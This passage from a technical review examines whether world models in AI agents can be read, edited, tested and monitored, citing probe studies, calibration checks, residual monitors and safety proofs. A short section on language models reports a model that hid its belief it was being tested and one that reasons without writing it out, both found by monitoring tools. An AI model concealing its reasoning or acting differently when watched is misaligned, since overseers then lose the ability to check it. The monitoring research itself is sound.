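The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score provide no information about the world models, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The results for the ball are more informative, but the part of IRIS that compresses each image already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the part that makes predictions raised this only to 0.85. Zhang's probes read one frame at a time, so they may also miss information about movement.

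A world model can encode a ball's position without reliably predicting where the ball will go. Probes read the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from DIAMOND (R² = 0.98), but Lu, Xia and colleagues found DIAMOND's world model, like those of four other Pong agents, unreliable when a different policy chose the actions.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses the information. That conclusion seems too strong, because a larger push in almost any direction is likely to change a network's output more. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way, and describes no comparison with pushes in random directions.

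Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter standard. An edit to a world model should start the intended sequence of later predictions, differ in effect from random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target, and leave unrelated information unchanged.

World models may also be hard to read for more general reasons. *Compact but Moving* (2026) points out that an internal state can be compact without preserving everything needed to predict the future, and that a meaningful variable may be spread across many parts of the network. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that models trained with current objectives neither recover the process that generated the data nor learn its dynamics faithfully. If so, even a perfect reading of a model's internal state could mislead people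 about the world, though it could still show what the agent relies on.

### Plans inside an agent without a world model

Some of the best evidence that internal predictions can drive behaviour comes from DRC, which has no explicit forward model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC agent trained on 250 million steps of Sokoban. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

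One hypothesis was that the agent plans by tracking two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact is one of four directions or "never". Linear probes given only the agent's 32 activations for a square predicted these facts far better than probes given the board itself.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles the agent dropped a short route that was blocked and found a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows became better predictions of what it went on to do.

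To test whether the plans caused the agent's behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits of similar size that used random probes.

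| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random edits had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. People could read this agent's plans, the plans affected what it did, and changing them usually changed its behaviour in the intended way. By contrast, the model that Richens and colleagues extract from an agent's policy need not exist anywhere in the agent's internal activity.

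The agent's plans predict where it will go and which way it will push the boxes, but the experiment doesn't show that the network could predict the result of an arbitrary action, as a full forward model would. The method also depended on a good guess about what to look for. Sokoban's grid made it natural to look for plans square by square, but a robot's camera images have no comparable structure to guide the search. Chung and colleagues' general-purpose predictor improved only moderately when given DRC's activity, perhaps because it had no such guess built in, though their agent also had a tenth as much training.

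The study supports the idea that people can inspect agents, but it also weakens one argument for forward models. If researchers can find and change plans in a model-free agent, an agent's plans can be readable without a forward model. With a forward model, though, researchers don't have to search for the plans.

### Changing a world model's predictions

An edit to a world model has to last, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tested whether a single correction still helps after the editing stops. They used DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three tasks: Crafter, the game that Singh and colleagues adapted; Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game. Each test had four steps:

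1. The world model receives some real frames, then makes four predictions without any editing.
2. An editing method changes the model's internal activity once, while it makes the next prediction.
3. The model makes eight more predictions on its own. An unedited copy does the same with identical actions and random noise.
4. A program scores both sets of predictions against what really happened.

The first intervention replaced the model's activity with the activity it would have had after seeing the real observation. In one CoinRun case, this raised the accuracy of STORM's predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. About a third of the original gain remained, although accuracy with the edit had fallen slightly below the initial 72.2%.

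This replacement shows what an edit could achieve, but it isn't practical because it needs the observation the model is trying to predict, which an agent with late feedback doesn't have yet. The researchers therefore also tested ten editing methods fitted to training examples. Some shift the activity along a direction found by a probe, and others use a small network to learn a correction.

The table shows the average gain over the unedited model, in percentage points. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a task. The last column shows whichever fitted method did best on the test, which biases the comparison in favour of the fitted methods.

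| World model | Task | Replacement, at once | Replacement, next 8 steps | Best fitted method, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
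| STORM | Cartpole | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Replacement improved the later predictions in all nine combinations, so a correction in the right place can have a lasting effect. The fitted methods had small, inconsistent effects, many indistinguishable from zero, and no method was consistently best. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on the test than on the examples used to tune them, and 25 helped on those examples but did harm on the test.

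Some edits failed because they were too small and others because they pushed in the wrong direction. The methods had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, so more data might help. Yao and colleagues also trained one of the methods to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. This version did better than the original over the eight steps in five of the nine combinations. The largest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, from 0.3 to 3.2 points, but on CoinRun DIAMOND went from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.2.

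To trace how an edit persists, the researchers also restored one part of the model to its unedited value and checked how much of the effect disappeared. In DIAMOND, the effect persisted mainly through the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, it persisted through the deterministic memory, even though the edit had changed only the random part of the latent state. In STORM, it persisted through both the latest state and the stored history. An engineer who wants a lasting correction should probably edit those parts directly.

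These results are much less encouraging than those for the Sokoban agent, but the tests differed. Bush and colleagues repeated most of their edit at every step and measured what the agent did. Yao and colleagues edited only once, fixed the actions in advance and measured only predictions. *RolloutFaith* therefore shows how hard it is to change a prediction reliably, but not whether changing it would make an agent act differently.

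### Reading language models

A language-model agent can write out its predictions and reasons, but may leave out things that affect its actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

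*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which one network describes a language model's internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

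Cammarata's more optimistic working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this holds up, a network's activity would be much easier to read, but researchers would still need interventions to find out which parts of it caused a given action.

### Designing an agent for inspection

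If a designer wants to use a log to explain an agent's actions, the agent should choose among a few simulated actions and record each one with its predictions and score. The model should predict quantities that people can understand, including ones that matter for safety but don't affect the reward. The designer can then change a recorded prediction, rerun the choice and check whether it changes as expected.

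Planning adds to the delay, however, so a fast robot may have to use a policy that acts without planning. Designers can still predict what that policy will do by simulating it in a separate world model. They should label those rollouts as forecasts of the agent's behaviour so that nobody mistakes them for the agent's reasons for acting.

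## Testing whether an agent's predictions can be trusted in use

Readable predictions are useful only if they are accurate enough for the decisions that depend on them. A designer can do most of the checking before deployment, using recordings, simulators and supervised trials. Some faults appear only in use, so the agent also needs a monitor and a safe action to take when the monitor raises an alarm.

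### Scoring predictions at the real delay

If readings arrive 13 steps late, the test should start the model from a reading 13 steps old, feed in the commands the agent has sent since then, and compare the model's prediction with the actual state at the end of those 13 steps. One-step scores can rank models wrongly, as they did for the humanoid predictors. The commands should come from the finished policy, because a model that is accurate for one policy may fail for another.

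The score also has to be compared with a baseline. A cart moving at 0.1 m/s covers 2.6 cm in 260 ms, so a model with an average error of 2 cm is only slightly better than assuming the cart stands still. Common measures of video quality can also reward a model for predicting no motion. In *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people graded whether generated robot videos showed the same outcome as real runs. Models whose backgrounds looked steadier tended to get lower grades (a correlation of −0.45), partly because a motionless video has a perfectly steady background but shows no response to commands.

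### Checking calibration

If a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Suppose the cart's model gives a range for each predicted position that should contain the true position 90% of the time. In 200 separate test runs, about 180 positions should fall inside their ranges, and chance will rarely shift that count by more than nine. If only 150 fall inside, the ranges are too narrow. The simplest fix is to widen them all by the same factor until they contain about 90% of the true positions in new recordings.

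A good overall result can hide poor predictions in particular conditions. If 171 of 180 dry runs fall inside their predicted ranges but only 9 of 20 wet runs do, the overall rate is 90%, yet the model is wrong more than half the time on a wet track. The designer should therefore check each delay, speed and type of surface separately.

Calibration isn't enough for choosing actions. If 70% of grasps succeed, a model that gives every grasp a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good grasps from bad ones. A common measure of how well a model distinguishes them is AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

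Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, trained NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy on altered demonstrations, including many that failed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of failing action sequences that the model rated above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74. On a group of longer tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also rated 99% of successes at or below 0.5. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.49, no better than guessing.

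### Going beyond the training conditions

Stress tests should get harder until the agent fails, so that its designers know its limit. If training covered delays of up to 13 steps, they could test delays of 20 and 30 steps, and delays that jump during a run. Some agents cope well with delays longer than those they trained on, as DA-Dreamer did in tests by Karamzade and colleagues.

Tests should drop readings in bursts as well as singly. At 50 readings a second, a program that drops each reading independently with a probability of 10% will drop five in a row only about once every 37 minutes, but a robot that drives behind a metal cabinet may lose 50 in a row. Noise in the readings and noise in the commands need separate tests, because filtering the readings doesn't make a motor follow its commands more accurately.

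An agent's own warning signals can also fail under unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether five separately trained predictors disagreed more where their errors were larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a trained policy chose the actions and 0.03 when the actions were random. An agent that slows down only when its predictors disagree would therefore get little warning of large errors under unfamiliar conditions.

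### Checking that actions have the right effects

Suppose a cart would travel 50 cm in the next quarter of a second if it coasted and 37.5 cm if it braked. A model that predicts 43 cm for coasting and 45 cm for braking is off by less than 8 cm each time, but it implies that braking makes the cart go further. To catch this error, an assessor has to try both actions from the same starting state, in the model and in reality, and compare the predicted difference in distance with the real one.

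Vakalis did this with simulated bodies. On Cheetah, a running body, the test changed the commands for five steps and measured the effect on its speed. Vakalis first checked that a probe could read the speed from the model's internal state and detect the real effects of the commands. The score is R², where 0 means no better than predicting that changing the commands has no effect.

Three copies of LeWorldModel scored between −6.33 and −3.36. Overall, their internal features changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change related to speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been. The probe is weak here, scoring only 0.13 to 0.20 on real outcomes, but the three copies scored far lower. Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, scored close to 0. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, two copies of LeWorldModel scored above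 zero and one scored below, so the severe fault does not always appear.

An agent can predict rewards well and still predict the effects of its actions poorly. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a model-based agent. All five predicted rewards about equally well, but the largest was worst at predicting how actions changed the body, and its performance collapsed. The comparison covered only five related models, so the result may not hold for other agents.

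In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video world models follow commands. They ran six models on more than 18,000 cases from three robot simulators. The table gives the lowest and highest scores, out of 100, for any model in any simulator. Each test has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A small change in the command has a proportionate effect | 32.6 | 77.0 |
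| The arm follows movements taken from a different task | 41.5 | 82.5 |
| The arm reproduces the style of different people and policies | 35.3 | 78.2 |
| Objects stay still when nothing touches them | 37.1 | 77.5 |
| Objects respond correctly to pushing, pulling, shaking and so on | 15.8 | 30.2 |

The models often predicted false contact. When a scene looked as if the gripper was about to move an object but the commands ruled this out, the models predicted that the object would stay still in only 39% of cases on average. They also followed commands less accurately as the movements became less typical of the task. All six did worse on commands from half-trained policies than on commands from well-trained ones, which is a problem for using a world model to evaluate policies.

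In a block-stacking example, Co and colleagues increased an error in the robot's commands until the task failed. It failed at an error of 0.05 in the simulator, but not until 0.374 in the predictions of LingBot-VA, one of the better models, and 1.78 in those of Cosmos-3-Nano. A designer who relied on Cosmos-3-Nano would overestimate the robot's tolerance for such errors by a factor of 36.

*PrimeSim* (2026), published in November, reports 85.7 on the test of untouched objects in LIBERO, where the best of the original six models scored 77.5. Its score on responses to contact was still low, at 37.1 compared with 25.0. Editing a finished model does not reliably fix such faults, because Yao and colleagues found that corrections often fade over later predictions.

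In the strategy game of *CivWorldBench*, most language models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance. But nearly all the models misjudged the size of the effect so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

### Forecasting success on a real robot

Engineers also want to know whether a policy that succeeds inside a world model will succeed on a robot. In the usual test, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next camera images, and the policy uses them to choose its next action. A person or another AI model then judges whether the generated video shows success.

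*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used Google DeepMind's Veo video generator to predict the success rates of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, then compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions correctly but predicted success rates that were too low. The researchers also edited the scenes in four ways, including adding toys, changing the background and swapping in unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, the predicted success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

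The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. The simulated robot, when told to close a laptop, closed it with scissors lying on it, and the real robot did the same when the researchers staged the scene with props. But simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

Later studies report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a public leaderboard of real-robot results in about 100 GPU-hours. *PlayWorld* (2026) covers a wider range of policies, some deliberately poor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes an easier test, in which the world model replayed actions recorded on real robots, so its errors couldn't affect the policy's actions. *BWM* (2026) compares world models with a conventional simulator instead of real robots.

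| Study | Policies | Compared with | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots, recorded actions | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | 18 | Real robots | 0.877 |
| *BWM* | 5 | Simulator | 0.978 |

A high correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is too high. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models overestimated success, whereas Veo underestimated it. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of the overestimation in its baseline model to failed grasps that the model predicted as successes. Extra training on the effects of altered actions cut the average error in success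 rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. The world model Ctrl-World scored 0.986 in the comparison that *BWM* reports, but 0.173 when Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested it on the same simulator. They calculated the correlation for each task separately and then averaged the results, and they used a different set of five policies. The seven world models they tested scored between −0.307 and 0.597. Their test is harder, but high scores are possible, since rerunning the simulator scored 0.942.

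The models were also poor at predicting when a policy would stop working. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate was much lower in one than in the other, and the world models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one no change, and two a drop of 20 percentage points.

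Success inside a world model is a reasonable basis for choosing which policies to test on a real robot, especially when the policies differ a lot in quality. It is not enough to establish how often the robot will fail, or in what conditions.

### Watching the residual

Once the agent is running, every late reading is a new test of its forward model. A program can compare the reading with the prediction stored for the moment the sensor took it, as in the Smith predictor, and raise an alarm if the difference is unusually large.

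The delay limits how soon this monitor can detect a fault. Suppose a robot takes 50 readings a second, each reaches the monitor 13 steps late, and a wheel starts to slip at step 100. The first reading that could show the slip arrives at step 113, at least 260 ms after the slip began. A robot moving at 1 m/s has gone 26 cm by then. If the monitor waits for three abnormal readings in a row, the distance grows to 30 cm, and braking at 4 m/s² adds 12.5 cm. The robot therefore needs more than 42 cm of clear space, even if its brakes respond at once.

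The robot can shorten its stopping distance by slowing down (at 0.54 m/s it would stop within 20 cm of the fault) or by carrying a sensor with less delay, such as a bumper wired directly to the brakes. A better forward model doesn't shorten this distance.

The residual, which is the difference between the predicted and actual readings, tests the model only on actions the agent takes. If a planner never brakes hard because its model wrongly predicts a skid, no reading will ever contradict that prediction. A lost reading also produces no residual, so the monitor needs a timer that raises an alarm when nothing has arrived for too long.

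### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose that in normal operation the residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that a fault shifts them all by 4 cm. The table shows the trade-off at 50 readings a second, assuming the residuals are independent.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the fault at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
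| One residual beyond 3 cm | 7 seconds | 84% |
| One residual beyond 4 cm | 5 minutes | 50% |
| One residual beyond 5 cm | 10 hours | 16% |
| Three in a row beyond 3 cm | 12 days | 60%, but two readings later |

The last rule looks best partly because the comparison assumes that residuals are independent. Neighbouring residuals tend to be similar because their predictions share most of their commands and much of the same error. Large residuals are also usually more common than a bell curve implies. A designer should therefore record residuals over many hours of normal work, count how often each rule would have raised an alarm, and choose the most sensitive rule with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

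How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much each one disrupts the robot's work. If each one stops the robot for ten seconds, the robot stands still more than half the time under the first rule and only 3% of the time under the second. But if real faults occur once every ten hours, the second rule still produces more than 100 false alarms for each real fault, and the people supervising the robot will probably start to ignore the alarms.

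A detector that catches more failures can also raise more false alarms. After Xu and colleagues retrained their model, a detector with a fixed threshold caught far more of the failing sequences in the first group of tasks, but it also wrongly flagged 38% of the successful ones, up from 31%.

### When stopping isn't safe

An alarm is useful only if the agent has something safer to do. For the cart, the safer action is usually braking. But a drone that stops its motors falls, a two-legged robot can't freeze in mid-stride, and an arm that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a sudden obstacle with one fast sensor. Waiting for the slower sensors could cause a collision, and braking may not be enough, so the car has to find the safest way around the obstacle with incomplete information.

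The fallback should depend as little as possible on the part that has failed. If the residual shows that the forward model is wrong, the agent shouldn't use that model to plan its recovery. A drone might switch to a simple controller that holds it level using its onboard motion sensors, then descend slowly. The agent also has to keep the fallback available. A cart that is too close to a wall can't brake in time, so at every step the controller should check that the cart could still stop before the wall from the worst position consistent with its last reading.

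A software agent can usually pause, but pausing may leave a job half done. If an agent stops after deleting an old database and before restoring the new one, users have neither. An agent should prepare a way to undo or complete each group of actions before starting it.

### An early robot that simulated harm

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. The robot repeatedly simulated its possible next movements and ruled out those that would lead to harm before choosing one. A second robot stood in for a person heading for a hole in the floor. The first robot normally went straight to its own goal, but when its simulations showed the second robot falling in, it changed course to block the way.

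When two stand-ins for people headed for danger, the robot sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. It kept recalculating and could switch from one to the other until it was too late to save either. The failure came from the decision rule, which didn't commit the robot to a rescue it had begun. Testing only the simulator's predictions would not have revealed this, so designers also have to test the complete agent.

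### Proving that actions are safe

Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed combining three components to get a stronger guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. (Their "world model" need not be learned from data.)

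In such a proof for the cart, we assume that the cart never exceeds 2 m/s and can always brake at 3 m/s² or more, that the latest reading is never more than 350 ms old, and that the controller acts every 50 ms. The specification is that the cart never touches the wall. The controller's rule is to brake to a stop as soon as the latest reading shows less than 1.5 m to the wall.

If the reading is at least 1.5 m, the cart is actually at least 1.5 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.8 m away, and at least 0.7 m away by the next decision. Stopping from 2 m/s takes at most 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 m, so a cart that starts at a safe distance always stops short of the wall. This holds no matter which network drives the cart the rest of the time, provided the rule can override it.

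The main objection is that the guarantee holds only where the model is accurate. On a wet track where the cart can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping takes a metre and the cart may hit the wall. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is now false. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can model the physical world, or measure its current state, well enough to support strong guarantees about what AI systems do in it.

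Supporters can reply that an incomplete model is enough if its assumptions are cautious. If the designer assumes that the brakes slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s², the same argument works with a limit of 2.2 m, though the cart then has to start braking sooner than it usually needs to. The assumptions are also written down, so engineers can test them, and a monitor can switch to a fallback when readings contradict them. This reply is strong for a cart, whose safety depends on a few measurable quantities, but much weaker for a robot that tidies kitchens. Nobody has a short list of what can go wrong there, the best learned models still predict contact between objects that don't touch, and any monitor can detect a broken assumption only after the delay.

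In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. Other work deals with uncertainty about the model itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a system that keeps many candidate models and weights them by how well they fit the data. Before each action, the system searches for a plausible but pessimistic model, and blocks the action if that model gives too high a probability of harm. They prove bounds on the true probability of harm, but the proofs assume that one of the candidates is correct.
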